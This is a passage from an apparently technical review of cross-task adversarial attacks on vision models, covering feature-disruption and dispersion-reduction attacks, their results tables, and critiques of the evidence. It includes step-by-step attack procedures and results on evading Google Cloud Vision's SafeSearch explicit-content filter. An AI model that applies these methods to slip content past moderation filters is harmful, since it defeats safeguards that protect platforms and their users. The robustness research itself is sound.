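| JPEG, quality 20 | 40.04 | 19.13 | 4.58 | 68.82 | 53.08 | 35.54 |
| Total-variation smoothing, stronger setting | 42.79 | 32.21 | 9.56 | 70.38 | 59.52 | 34.57 |
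| Median filter | 43.48 | 19.59 | 5.05 | 75.65 | 49.18 | 30.52 |

RetinaNet lost 58% of its score at a budget of 8 and 90% at 16. SegNet lost 34% and 59% of its pixel accuracy at the same budgets. These losses are not comparable with losses in mIoU, because pixel accuracy gives most weight to classes that fill much of the image, such as road and sky.

The median filter made every attacked score slightly worse. Heavy JPEG compression lowered RetinaNet's clean score by a quarter and didn't help against the attack. Only smoothing gave substantial protection, mainly at the smaller budget, where it raised RetinaNet's score under attack from 22.75 to 32.21. Smoothing also removed NRDM's advantage over DIM on Inception v3, raising accuracy from 5.1% to 24.0% under NRDM but only from 12.9% to 15.8% under DIM.

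The drops on both tasks are large, but the experiment cannot show that the feature objective caused them, because Naseer and colleagues didn't test RetinaNet or SegNet with a loss-based attack or with random noise of equal strength. In *Regional Homogeneity*, a loss-based attack with momentum and random input transformations cut a detector's score by 48% at the same budget of 16, so an ordinary loss would probably have produced some of NRDM's effect. Naseer and colleagues also don't name RetinaNet's backbone, so it is unclear how much the detector had in common with VGG-16.

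The attack also depends on the choice of surrogate. Naseer and colleagues report that Inception and ResNet surrogates did not allow enough distortion within the budget for this kind of attack. If the attack worked only because networks share features, other good ImageNet classifiers should have worked equally well. VGG-16 may have some property that makes it an unusually good surrogate, whatever objective the attacker maximises.

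### Choosing which features to raise and lower

NRDM pushes features away from their clean values in any direction. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) chose a specific direction for their Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), which weakens the activations that are strong on the clean image and strengthens the weak ones. They assume that strong activations support the network's current prediction, but acknowledge that this assumption is only an approximation.

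At each position in a feature map, FDA takes the mean of the clean activations over all channels. The set Aᵢ contains the activations of layer i that lie above this mean, and Bᵢ contains those below it. The attack maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ \log \|l_i(x')_{B_i}\|_2 - \log \|l_i(x')_{A_i}\|_2 \right]$$

over the non-linear layers of the network, where lᵢ(x′) stands for the activations on the altered image.

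Suppose a layer has a single position with four channels, whose clean values are 0, 1, 2 and 9. The mean is 3, so FDA pushes the 9 down and the other values up. The layer's score starts at log(2.24 / 9) = −1.39. If the perturbation changes the values to 3, 4, 5 and 2, the score rises to log(7.07 / 2) = 1.26. Making all four values equal, which is the goal of the dispersion reduction attack, would give 0.55. The score's gradient is normally nonzero at the clean image, so unlike NRDM, FDA does not need a random first step.

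Ganeshan and colleagues designed FDA because they suspected that loss-based attacks change a classifier's label but leave most of its features intact. They tested this with feature inversion, which searches for an image whose features match a given set. When they inverted the late-layer features of an image attacked with PGD, the result looked much like the inversion of the clean image's features. When they used FDA instead, the original content was no longer recognisable in the inversion.

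They also measured the cosine distance between clean and altered features just before the final layer, averaged over 1,000 images at a budget of 8. This distance is 0 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. On ResNet-152 it was 0.49 for PGD and 0.81 for FDA. On Inception v3 it was 0.51 for PGD and 0.55 for FDA, so the claim that loss-based attacks spare the features holds better for ResNet-152 than for Inception v3. The ResNet-152 result also shows that an attacker using FDA's objective can strongly disrupt a ResNet's features within a small budget.

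The classifiers' outputs support the same conclusion. At a budget of 4, PGD changed 99.5% of ResNet-152's labels and FDA changed 97.7%. But PGD's new labels had ranked about 21st of 1,000 on average for the clean images, while FDA's had ranked about 413th. PGD often swapped the right label for a similar one. A version of PGD that aims for the least likely label produced more distant labels, but it left the original label at about rank 90, while FDA pushed it down to about 380.

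### Captioning and style transfer

A caption generator also depends on features, but it outputs a sentence. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, which was built from an ImageNet-trained Inception v3 and fine-tuned for two million steps. They used only the original, public Inception v3 for the attack. Each attack had a budget of 8 and ran for ten steps. CIDEr and SPICE compare the generated captions with human-written ones, and SPICE focuses on the objects and relations they mention.

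| Input to the captioner | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 103.21 | 18.07 |
| PGD | 47.95 | 9.60 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.23 | 10.02 |
| FDA | 4.90 | 2.04 |
| Pure noise in place of an image | 2.84 | 1.00 |

PGD reduced the CIDEr score by 54% and FDA reduced it by 95%, leaving FDA's captions hardly better than those for pure noise. This comparison is much stronger evidence for feature-level attacks than the RetinaNet result, because both attacks used the same surrogate, target, budget and number of steps. Fine-tuning the captioner barely protected it. When Ganeshan and colleagues used the captioner's own weights, FDA reduced CIDEr to 4.14, barely lower than with the public model. An attack designed for captioning only reduced it to 10.80 with the same access.

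However, the surrogate and the target had started from the same weights. The experiment therefore shows only that an attacker who knows which public model the engineers started from does not need their fine-tuned version. The result may not hold when the two backbones have different origins.

The style-transfer tests are weaker evidence, and Ganeshan and colleagues report only example pictures for them, with no scores. Style transfer redraws one picture in the manner of another, and the original method extracts the content of the first picture from a network's features. With that method, images attacked with PGD still gave normal results, whereas those attacked with FDA lost their content. They also attacked a network that performs style transfer in a single pass. It has no classification layer to supply a loss, so their PGD attack could not run on it, but FDA could. They had that network's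 weights, so this test did not measure transfer.

### Generators trained on middle layers

NRDM and FDA have to run a new optimisation for every image. A perturbation generator is a network that learns once how to alter images and then needs a single pass for each new one. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, trained such a generator on the features of a classifier with fixed weights. The generator receives a clean image x and outputs an altered one, which they clip to the budget to get x̂. They pass both through the classifier and compare the feature maps at one layer ℓ:

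$$L_{feat} = \|f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(\hat{x})\|_F^2$$

The subscript F means the squared differences are summed over the whole feature map. Training adjusts the generator's weights to increase this distance. The objective is essentially NRDM's, but the generator must learn changes that work on many images.

Nakka and Salzmann chose middle layers after visualising what the filters of several networks respond to. In these layers, filters in different networks responded to similar textures. Disrupting filters near the input took larger perturbations. Filters near the output differ between tasks, so attacks on them worked on the surrogate but transferred poorly. Nakka and Salzmann picked the exact layer by trying about five per surrogate, and the best layer did not depend on the target.

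The generators were tested on SSD, an object detector, with four different backbones and a perturbation budget of 16. The baselines were GAP and CDA, two generators trained with a cross-entropy loss on a classifier's output. The table gives SSD's mAP averaged over the four backbones, which was 62.7 on clean images.

| Surrogate and training images | GAP | CDA | Middle-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|
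| VGG-16, ImageNet | 12.6 | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 13.5 | 11.6 | 6.5 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 13.0 | 16.2 | 14.5 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 14.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| SqueezeNet, ImageNet | 19.2 | 20.1 | 10.4 |
| Average of the five, ImageNet | 14.5 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Average of the five, comics | 22.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 |

With ImageNet training images, the feature-level generators removed 85% of the detector's score on average, and the loss-based ones removed 77%. Attacks based on a classifier's loss therefore damaged the detector nearly as much. With VGG-16 or Inception v3 as the surrogate, one of the loss-based generators did better than the feature-level one.

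Feature-level generators had a clearer advantage when trained on comic-book pictures: they still removed 84% of the score, while loss-based generators removed about 65%. Nakka and Salzmann attribute this gap to overfitting to the training images when a generator is trained on the classifier's output.

Naseer and colleagues could not get enough distortion from a ResNet surrogate, but in these results a generator trained on ResNet-152 did more damage than one trained on VGG-16. The difficulty therefore seems to come from how NRDM optimises each image, or from its choice of layer, rather than from ResNet features themselves.

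Nakka and Salzmann did not include a noise control, which matters for this kind of attack. Their perturbations are repeating textures that match the filters they disrupt most. As with the stripes in *Regional Homogeneity*, the detector may be reacting partly to strong textures in general.

For classifiers, too, Wang and colleagues found in their review that attacks aiming for one chosen label consistently transfer better when they manipulate intermediate features rather than the final outputs.

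### The newest generators

Later work has kept the feature objective and changed other parts of the training. *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) looks inside the generator. The early blocks of a typical generator preserve the outlines of objects, and later blocks blur them. Jeong and colleagues suspected that the perturbation then drifts away from the objects to places where it does less harm.

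Their remedy uses a second copy of the generator, called a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's weights. Averaging smooths out short-lived fluctuations in training. The training objective, which the generator minimises, is

$$L = \cos\left(F_k(x), F_k(x_{adv})\right) + \lambda \, L_{cons}$$

The first term is the cosine similarity between the surrogate's clean and altered features, so lowering it pushes the features apart. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the generator when its early blocks differ too much from the teacher's. Only the teacher runs at test time, so the attack takes no more computation than before.

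Jeong and colleagues added this remedy to six existing generators and tested them on two segmentation models and two detectors. They used VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. SegFormer and DETR use transformers, so they differ from the surrogate in both architecture and task. BIA and FACL are feature-level generators from 2022 and 2024. The scores are mIoU for segmentation and mAP at a threshold of 0.5 for detection.

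| Generator | DeepLabV3+ (segmentation) | SegFormer (segmentation) | Faster R-CNN (detection) | DETR (detection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.21 | 71.89 | 61.01 | 62.36 |
| CDA (loss-based) | 25.63 | 20.16 | 32.78 | 26.29 |
| Nakka and Salzmann's | 23.71 | 26.97 | 29.39 | 22.41 |
| BIA | 23.89 | 25.60 | 28.43 | 21.01 |
| FACL | 23.75 | 26.40 | 27.94 | 20.91 |
| BIA with the new remedy | 22.05 | 24.75 | 28.34 | 20.72 |

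Every generator in the table removed at least 46% of every target's score, and most removed more than 60%. This is substantial cross-task damage at a moderate budget, although there was again no noise control. The feature-level generators damaged both detectors more than CDA did. On segmentation, CDA left the lowest average score of the existing generators because it was so effective against SegFormer.

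Attacks on these tasks have improved slowly since 2021. FACL lowered the detectors' average score by only 1.5 points more than Nakka and Salzmann's generator did. Adding the new remedy to a generator lowered average scores by at most 1.4 more points on either task. On classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, the remedy lowered average accuracy by up to 15 points.

In an ablation, Jeong and colleagues applied the remedy to different blocks, and the results only partly fit their explanation. Stabilising the early blocks worked best on classifiers. But stabilising the late blocks gave the lowest segmentation score, 22.82 mIoU against 23.40, and the choice of block made almost no difference on detection.

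## Attacks that flatten internal features

Dispersion reduction pulls all the values in a feature map towards a single number, whereas NRDM pushes features away from their clean values without specifying where they should end up. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2020) developed dispersion reduction in *Enhancing Cross-Task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* to model a criminal who has to get past several detection systems at once. For example, a website might block pornographic images carrying advertising links by screening uploads with one model that recognises sexual content and another that reads text. An attacker who doesn't know which tasks these models perform cannot choose the right loss to attack.

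### Lowering the contrast of a feature map

If someone keeps lowering the contrast of a photograph, every pixel ends up the same shade and the objects disappear. Lu and colleagues expected that lowering the "contrast" of a feature map would likewise leave the later layers with nothing to recognise, whatever the task. They measure this contrast by the dispersion of the feature map, which they define as the standard deviation of all its values:

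$$g(F) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(F_i - \bar{F}\right)^2}$$

Here F₁ to F_N are the values in the feature map and F̄ is their mean. The attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \; g(F_k(x')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where F_k(x′) is the feature map that the surrogate computes at layer k. The lowest possible value is zero, which the attack would reach if all the values became equal. For VGG-16, Lu and colleagues chose conv3-3, the same layer that NRDM attacks. Its feature map for a 224-by-224 image has 56 × 56 positions and 256 channels, so the objective reduces 802,816 values to one number. It needs no label, and any public classifier can serve as the surrogate.

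The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. Run the surrogate up to layer k and compute the standard deviation of the feature map.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel value on that standard deviation.
4. Move the pixels in the direction that lowers it.
5. Clip every pixel value to within ε of its original value, and go back to step 2.

Unlike NRDM, the attack needs no random noise to get started, because the gradient is normally nonzero at the clean image.

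The fourth step of the published algorithm subtracts the raw gradient, with no step size, but Lu and colleagues list 100 iterations with a step size of 4 for most experiments. If each iteration uses only the sign of the gradient, as in I-FGSM, a pixel value can reach the limit of a 16-level budget in four iterations. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the work, used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size to each pixel.

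### Why middle layers work best

Lu and colleagues attacked eleven convolutional layers of VGG-16 in turn, using images from PASCAL VOC, and tested the altered images on detectors and segmentation models. Attacks on the middle layers did the most damage and also reduced the standard deviation the most. They infer that the pixel budget limits how far the standard deviation can fall in the early layers, and that it is already small near the output. An attacker can therefore choose a layer by measuring how far the standard deviation falls on the surrogate, without testing any target.

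Their second reason is that early layers detect simple patterns that many vision models probably share. The two reasons are separate. Middle layers might work best only because an attacker can change them most, even if the target's features are no more similar there than elsewhere.

The case for middle layers is weaker on other surrogates. Jia and colleagues tested a shallow, a middle and a deep layer in each of two surrogates on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two classifiers and the mAP of two detectors at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

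| Surrogate and layer | Inception v3 | DenseNet | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, shallow | 52.5 | 29.3 | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| VGG-16, middle | 28.7 | 34.6 | 18.3 | 33.8 |
| VGG-16, deep | 35.5 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, shallow | 53.7 | 63.1 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152, middle | 25.8 | 34.7 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-152, deep | 28.4 | 41.5 | 20.5 | 38.5 |

The middle layer did the most damage in five of the eight comparisons. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, however, attacking the deep layer hurt both detectors more, lowering RetinaNet's score to 20.5, compared with 29.5 for the middle layer. Jia and colleagues still chose the middle layer for both surrogates. The 2020 paper did the same, so its ResNet-152 results may understate how much the attack can harm detectors.

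In *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification*, Haleta, Likhomanov and Sokol (2021) raised the dispersion instead of lowering it and saw a similar difference between architectures. On VGG-16, transfer rose steadily towards the middle layers and then fell. On ResNet-101, MobileNetV2 and Inception v3, it fluctuated, with no clear best layer. They suggest that ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2 behave like a mixture of networks of different depths because their skip connections let signals bypass layers. Inception blocks combine features of several sizes in the same layer, which may also make the progression from simple to complex features across layers less clear.

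### The linear argument

Lu and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why flattening should hurt. Let **a** be a list of n features and let class i have the score yᵢ = **w**ᵢ · **a**, where **w**ᵢ is the list of weights for that class. A small move of size α in the direction that lowers the standard deviation gives

$$\mathbf{a}' \approx \mathbf{a} - \alpha \, \frac{\mathbf{a} - \bar{a}\mathbf{1}}{(n-1)\,\mathrm{Std}(\mathbf{a})}$$

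where ā is the average feature and **1** is a list of ones. Multiplying by the weights of the correct class c gives the change in its score:

$$\Delta y_c = -\alpha \, \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{w}_c, \mathbf{a})}{\mathrm{Std}(\mathbf{a})}$$

The published formulas have a different constant factor, which doesn't affect the sign. The covariance is positive when the class's largest weights are on the strongest features. Lu and colleagues argue that this must be true for a correctly classified image, because the correct class could not otherwise have such a high score. Flattening then lowers that score. They extend the argument to any activation that is large when the network detects something useful, and conclude that the attack works regardless of the task.

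This argument has two gaps. First, a high score does not guarantee a positive covariance, because a class can score highly when its weights are large overall, even if they don't match the pattern of the features. For example, with weights (1, 2) and features (3, 2), the score is 7, and flattening the features completely to (2.5, 2.5) raises it to 7.5.

Second, the argument covers only the correct class, whereas the label depends on how that class compares with the others. Suppose flattening moves every feature the same fraction c of the way to the mean, so that **a**′ = **a** − c(**a** − ā**1**). Then every score becomes

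$$y_i' = (1-c)\,y_i + c\,\bar{a}\,s_i$$

where sᵢ is the sum of the weights for class i. Each score moves towards a constant, āsᵢ. If the weights of every class have the same sum, this constant is the same for all of them. The gaps between the scores shrink, but the top class stays on top unless c reaches 1.

For example, take the features (4, 1, 1, 0), whose mean is 1.5, and c = 0.5. Flattening changes them to (2.75, 1.25, 1.25, 0.75). If there are only two classes, and their scores are the first and second features, the scores change from 4 and 1 to 2.75 and 1.25. The probability of the first class falls from 95% to 82%, and the predicted label stays the same.

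A loss of confidence can still matter to a detector, because detectors normally discard boxes below a confidence threshold. If the threshold in this example were a score of 3, the object would disappear even though its class still ranked first. Lu and colleagues observed this effect in the supplement to the 2020 paper and called it a "vanishing attack". But almost any serious damage to the features could make objects disappear, so the observation only weakly supports the model.

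Segmentation models usually have no such threshold and give each pixel the class with the highest score. In the toy model, an even shrink could change a pixel's label only if the classes differ in their weight sums or in the constants that networks add to their scores. If the second class had an added constant of 2, flattening would change the clean scores of 4 and 3 to 2.75 and 3.25, and the pixel's label would switch to the second class.

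The toy model also implies that layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, would cancel an even shrink, because it subtracts the mean of the features and divides by their standard deviation. In the example, the distances from the mean are 2.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 before flattening. Flattening halves both these distances and the standard deviation, so the normalised features stay the same. Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, would not cancel the shrink, because at test time it uses fixed averages from training.

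These results follow from the toy model, and real networks can behave differently. An attacker can change features only by changing pixels, so some features will move towards the mean more than others, and some may move away from it. The label changes suggest that this unevenness matters. Flattening the middle layer of VGG-16 left Inception v3 with an accuracy of 28.7%, which would be hard to explain if the attack only made the classifier less confident.

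### Results on detectors and segmentation models

Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on three ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-152, with a budget of 16. They tested the perturbations on five detectors and two segmentation models (DeepLabv3 and FCN, both with a ResNet-101 backbone), using 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from PASCAL VOC. The baselines were PGD, MI-FGSM, DIM and TI-DIM, which all used the classifier's loss. TI-DIM combines momentum, random transformations and translation averaging.

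Dispersion reduction lowered scores the most in 25 of 30 comparisons on detectors and 11 of 12 on segmentation models. Lu and colleagues report an average of 12.8 mAP for detectors under dispersion reduction, compared with 16.7 under TI-DIM, the best baseline. For segmentation models, they report 20.0 mIoU, compared with 25.9 under DIM.

The baseline averages combine two different settings, however. Lu and colleagues ran each baseline once with its usual settings (20 steps of size 1, or 1.6 for TI-DIM) and once with the settings of dispersion reduction (100 steps of size 4). Averaging their individual scores separately for each setting gives the following:

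| Attack | Detectors, usual settings (mAP) | Detectors, 100 steps of 4 (mAP) | Segmentation, usual settings (mIoU) | Segmentation, 100 steps of 4 (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.5 | 20.7 | 39.9 | 27.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 27.1 | 18.5 | 35.0 | 26.2 |
| DIM | 20.6 | 16.6 | 28.6 | 23.3 |
| TI-DIM | 18.7 | 14.7 | 28.9 | 23.9 |
| Dispersion reduction | – | 12.8 | – | 20.0 |

At equal settings, dispersion reduction's lead over the best baseline shrinks from 3.9 to 1.9 points on detectors and from 5.9 to 3.3 points on segmentation models. It still leads on both tasks, with scores 13% and 14% lower than the best baseline's. Lu and colleagues claim scores 52% and 31% lower, but even their combined averages for COCO and PASCAL VOC are only 23% lower on each task.

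Every baseline improved a lot with more and larger steps. Even after 500 steps, Lu and colleagues saw none of the overfitting that extra steps often cause when attacks transfer between classifiers. Part of the improvement may come from stronger perturbations. With 20 steps of size 1, a pixel can end at the maximum change of 16 only if at least 18 of the steps move it in the same direction. With steps of size 4, four steps in the same direction are enough.

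Dispersion reduction achieves much of its effect in the early steps. Lu and colleagues ran it on COCO images for 20 steps of size 1, which left four of the detectors at 10.9 mAP on average, compared with 14.6 for TI-DIM at its usual settings. With 100 steps of size 4, the same averages were 9.7 and 11.4. The lead shrank from 3.7 points in the 20-step run to 1.7 in the 100-step run, so dispersion reduction has its clearest advantage when the attacker can run only a few steps.

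Dispersion reduction weakens with a smaller perturbation budget. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it left YOLOv3 at 31.5 mAP and DeepLabv3 at 34.4 mIoU at a budget of 8, compared with about 21 for both at a budget of 16 with the same number and size of steps. The best baseline at a budget of 8 left them at 34.7 and 38.7. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, plain PGD did slightly more damage to YOLOv3 than dispersion reduction at the smaller budget (40.1 against 41.1 mAP).

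Using all three surrogates together barely helped. On COCO, the combined attack beat the best single surrogate on three of six targets, by at most 0.6 points. Lu and colleagues recommend against it because of the extra computation.

All the baselines are loss-based, and the comparison has no random-noise control. The results therefore can't show whether flattening is better than other ways of disrupting features, such as NRDM or FDA. Lu and colleagues call their work the first study of cross-task attacks, but Naseer and colleagues had already tested NRDM on a detector and a segmentation model in 2018.

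### Differences between targets

The choice of target affected the results more than the choice of surrogate did. The table gives the detectors' mAP on PASCAL VOC images. Lu and colleagues do not report scores for unaltered images, so the last row gives the scores under the mildest attack they ran (PGD from Inception v3, with 20 steps of size 1). The scores on unaltered images were presumably at least that high.

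| Attack | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion reduction from VGG-16 | 38.2 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Dispersion reduction from ResNet-152 | 43.8 | 12.4 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Dispersion reduction from Inception v3 | 45.1 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Mildest attack | 67.5 | 51.8 | 47.4 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

Perturbations from VGG-16 and ResNet-152 both reduced Faster R-CNN's score to 2.8, but they reduced YOLOv3's only to 38.2 and 43.8, respectively. Averaged over both datasets and all three surrogates, the detectors' scores ranged from 5.5 for Faster R-CNN to 32.3 for YOLOv3. Averaged over the detectors instead, the scores for the three surrogates ranged only from 9.8 to 17.5.

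The difference between YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN remained when both started from the same score, so YOLOv3's higher starting score doesn't explain it. Lu and colleagues also tested the attack on 5,000 ImageNet images, using each detector's own output on the clean image as the correct answer, so every detector started at 100. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, Faster R-CNN fell to 1.2 and YOLOv3 to 17.0. With ResNet-152, they fell to 1.3 and 21.0.

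A shared backbone family doesn't explain it well either. Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet all had a ResNet-50 backbone, which is closely related to ResNet-152, yet ResNet-152 and VGG-16 worked about equally well as surrogates for Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, and VGG-16 worked better for RetinaNet. In the DAG experiment, by contrast, changing the backbone hurt transfer badly, though at a far smaller budget.

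YOLOv3, which has a DarkNet-53 backbone, also accounts for all five detector comparisons that dispersion reduction lost. On PASCAL VOC it averaged 42.4 under dispersion reduction and 37.4 under TI-DIM with the same steps. Dispersion reduction's lead therefore comes entirely from the other four detectors, three of which share a backbone, and a different set of targets could have reversed the ranking.

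### Google Cloud Vision

The test closest to the criminal's situation used four services of Google Cloud Vision, a commercial product whose models Lu and colleagues could not inspect. The services label images, detect objects, flag explicit content (SafeSearch), and locate and read text. Because Google charges for queries, Lu and colleagues used only 100 images from each dataset.

Their category names did not match Google's, so they again scored each service against its own output on the clean images, which they gave a score of 100. For SafeSearch, they measured the share of pornographic images that it still rated as likely or very likely to be adult content. All attacks had a budget of 16.

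| Service and score | MI-FGSM from VGG-16 | DIM from VGG-16 | Dispersion reduction from VGG-16 | MI-FGSM from ResNet-152 | DIM from ResNet-152 | Dispersion reduction from ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (accuracy, %) | 41 | 39 | 23 | 37 | 49 | 25 |
| Objects (mAP) | 42.6 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 41.0 | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| SafeSearch (accuracy, %) | 62 | 57 | 35 | 61 | 60 | 31 |
| Text location (average precision) | 38.2 | 29.9 | 20.9 | 40.4 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
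| Words read correctly (%) | 15.9 | 16.1 | 4.1 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 9.5 |

Dispersion reduction was the strongest attack in nine of the ten comparisons, and DIM was narrowly ahead in the tenth. The difference is largest for explicit content, where roughly two-thirds of the dispersion reduction images got past the SafeSearch filter, compared with about two-fifths for the baselines. With 100 images, the margin of error on each percentage is about 8 to 10 points. Chance probably doesn't explain the SafeSearch gap, but it could explain the object detection gap between dispersion reduction and DIM on VGG-16 (32.9 against 36.5).

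The attacks in this comparison also used different optimisers. Dispersion reduction used Adam, while MI-FGSM and DIM took 20 of their usual sign steps. More and larger steps had helped every baseline on the public detectors, so some of the difference may come from the optimiser rather than the flattening. Lu and colleagues left out TI-DIM, their strongest baseline on detectors, and again had no noise control.

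They also did not test whether one image could get past several filters at once, which is the situation that motivates the attack. The SafeSearch images came from a collection of pornography and the text images from a different dataset. The experiment therefore shows that the method works on each service separately, but not how often a single image would defeat both the explicit-content filter and the text reader. Jia and colleagues had already published the same figures in May 2019, so the figures describe Google's models from that time.

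### Flattening only part of the feature map

Lu and colleagues also tried flattening only the strongest 20% of the values, which was much less effective. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, this left YOLOv3 at 44.6 mAP on COCO, compared with 21.2 when the attack flattened the whole feature map. DeepLabv3 stayed at 52.7 mIoU instead of 20.8. This is probably because flattening the strong values preserves their contrast with the rest. For example, if the strong values are 9 and 7 and the rest are near 0, changing both strong values to 8 makes them equal but leaves them, on average, just as far above the rest.

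Another variant altered only a box half as high and half as wide as the image, placed where the features were strongest. Changing this quarter of the pixels did almost as much damage as changing all of them, reducing the scores of YOLOv3 to 21.6 and DeepLabv3 to 21.3. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the variant fell further short of the full attack, leaving YOLOv3 at 29.2 rather than 24.8.

Yantao Lu, the first author of the 2020 paper, later worked on an attack that targets strong features more directly. In *Attentional Feature Erase*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) reduce the high values in several middle layers at once and use attention maps to combine the gradients from those layers. This brings the method closer to FDA, which also weakens strong activations. They report better results on Google Cloud Vision and public datasets than earlier attacks achieved.

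### Random blur

A second line of work keeps the attacker's objective and varies the image. *Boosting cross-task adversarial attack with random blur* (2022) adds random erasing and Gaussian blur to iterative attacks on classifiers. Like DIM, it aims to make the perturbations more varied. The paper reports that the resulting images also fool object detectors.

Blur doesn't depend on the attack's objective, so it can also be combined with dispersion reduction. Zeng, Gong and Jiang (2024) tested this combination on two detectors and two segmentation models in *Cross-Task Attack*. At a perturbation budget of 16, adding blur lowered the detectors' mAP by 1.6 and 1.4 points more than dispersion reduction alone, and the segmentation models' mIoU by 0.4 and 1.1 points more. However, dispersion reduction was much weaker in their rerun than in the original tests. Dispersion reduction doesn't use a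 classifier's loss, so it may be less prone to the overfitting that random changes are meant to prevent.

### Raising the dispersion instead

The most informative follow-up reverses the objective. Haleta and colleagues increase the standard deviation of a feature map by minimising

$$\eta \cdot g(F_k(x)) - g(F_k(x'))$$

where x is the clean image and η is a target factor, which they set to 2. As written, the first term is constant, so it has no effect on the gradient and η should make no difference. Haleta and colleagues nevertheless report that 2 worked best on a small sample. Their program may therefore stop once the dispersion has doubled, or penalise overshooting, but the formula doesn't include either.

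Haleta and colleagues compared raising and lowering the dispersion on object detection, segmentation and other tasks, using 200 steps and a perturbation budget of 16. They report that raising it did more damage in most cases. The advantage ranged from marginal to considerable, and they highlight DeepLabv3 as a case where it was large. Both attacks beat FGSM, I-FGSM and an older optimisation-based attack, but the comparison did not include momentum or DIM, which are harder to beat.

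Their explanation is that some channels of a feature map tend to rise when others fall. Flattening has to bring these opposing channels together, whereas amplification can push them further in their existing directions, so it produces more distortion for the same pixel budget. Flattening is also limited because a standard deviation can't fall below zero. Amplification has no such limit, so later layers receive values unlike any in training. Its perturbation is slightly more visible, with bright colours where dispersion reduction produces greyish patches.

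If amplification works at least as well, the linear argument cannot be the main explanation for either attack. In the earlier example, doubling every feature's distance from the mean changes (4, 1, 1, 0) to (6.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5). The correct answer's score rises from 4 to 6.5 and the other score falls from 1 to 0.5, so the toy model predicts that amplification makes the network more confident in the right answer. The contrast analogy fails in the same way, because moderately raising a photograph's contrast doesn't hide the objects in it. Both attacks move the features far from their clean values, and NRDM maximises that distance directly.

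*Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports a similar result for a different internal signal, the attention in the encoder of the detector DETR. The attack disperses the attention, changes its ranking, suppresses its peaks or permutes it. Each of these four methods reduced the detector from 42.1 mAP to below 3, while random noise with the same budget left it at 39.9. On a second detector, which uses a different form of attention and has a clean score of 56.8 mAP, the four methods left between 1.4 and 9.2 mAP, and noise left 56.2. The noise results rule out perturbation strength as the explanation. But the attacker had the detector's weights in these tests, so they show that many kinds of distortion can ruin a model's output but don't show that the distortions transfer equally well to other models.

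## Attacks that shift attention, and a second test of feature flattening

Dispersion reduction, dispersion amplification and NRDM all distort a feature map without regard to where in the image each value comes from. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues argued that this lack of direction is why such attacks transfer poorly between tasks. Their Cross-Task Attack (CTA) tries to shift a model's "attention" from the objects in an image to the background. Attention here means a heatmap of the regions that support the model's output, not the attention mechanism inside transformers. When they reran dispersion reduction for comparison, it did much less damage than in the original tests.

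### Grad-CAM heatmaps

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, showed how to turn the gradients of a convolutional network into a heatmap for any one of its classes. They use the last convolutional layer, whose features respond to things like object parts but still have a position in the image. The heatmap takes two formulas:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_k(i,j)}, \qquad A^c(i,j) = \max\left(0, \; \sum_k \alpha_k^c \, F_k(i,j)\right)$$

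Here F_k(i,j) is the value of channel k at position (i,j), Z is the number of positions, and y^c is the raw score for class c, before the network converts scores to probabilities. The weight α is the average effect of a channel on that score. The heatmap A is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative totals, which count against the class, set to zero. For VGG-16, A has only 14 by 14 cells, so it must be enlarged to cover the image.

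The heatmap depends on the chosen class, even when the image and its features stay the same. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the layer has two channels. The first is 4 at the dog and 0 at the cat, and the second is 0 at the dog and 3 at the cat. If the weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −1, the heatmap is 2 at the dog and 0 at the cat. If the weights for "cat" are −0.5 and 1, it is 0 at the dog and 3 at the cat.

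A heatmap is also only a rough guide to which regions matter. A more direct test covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the class score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with this test on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Three older methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220.

### How the Cross-Task Attack works

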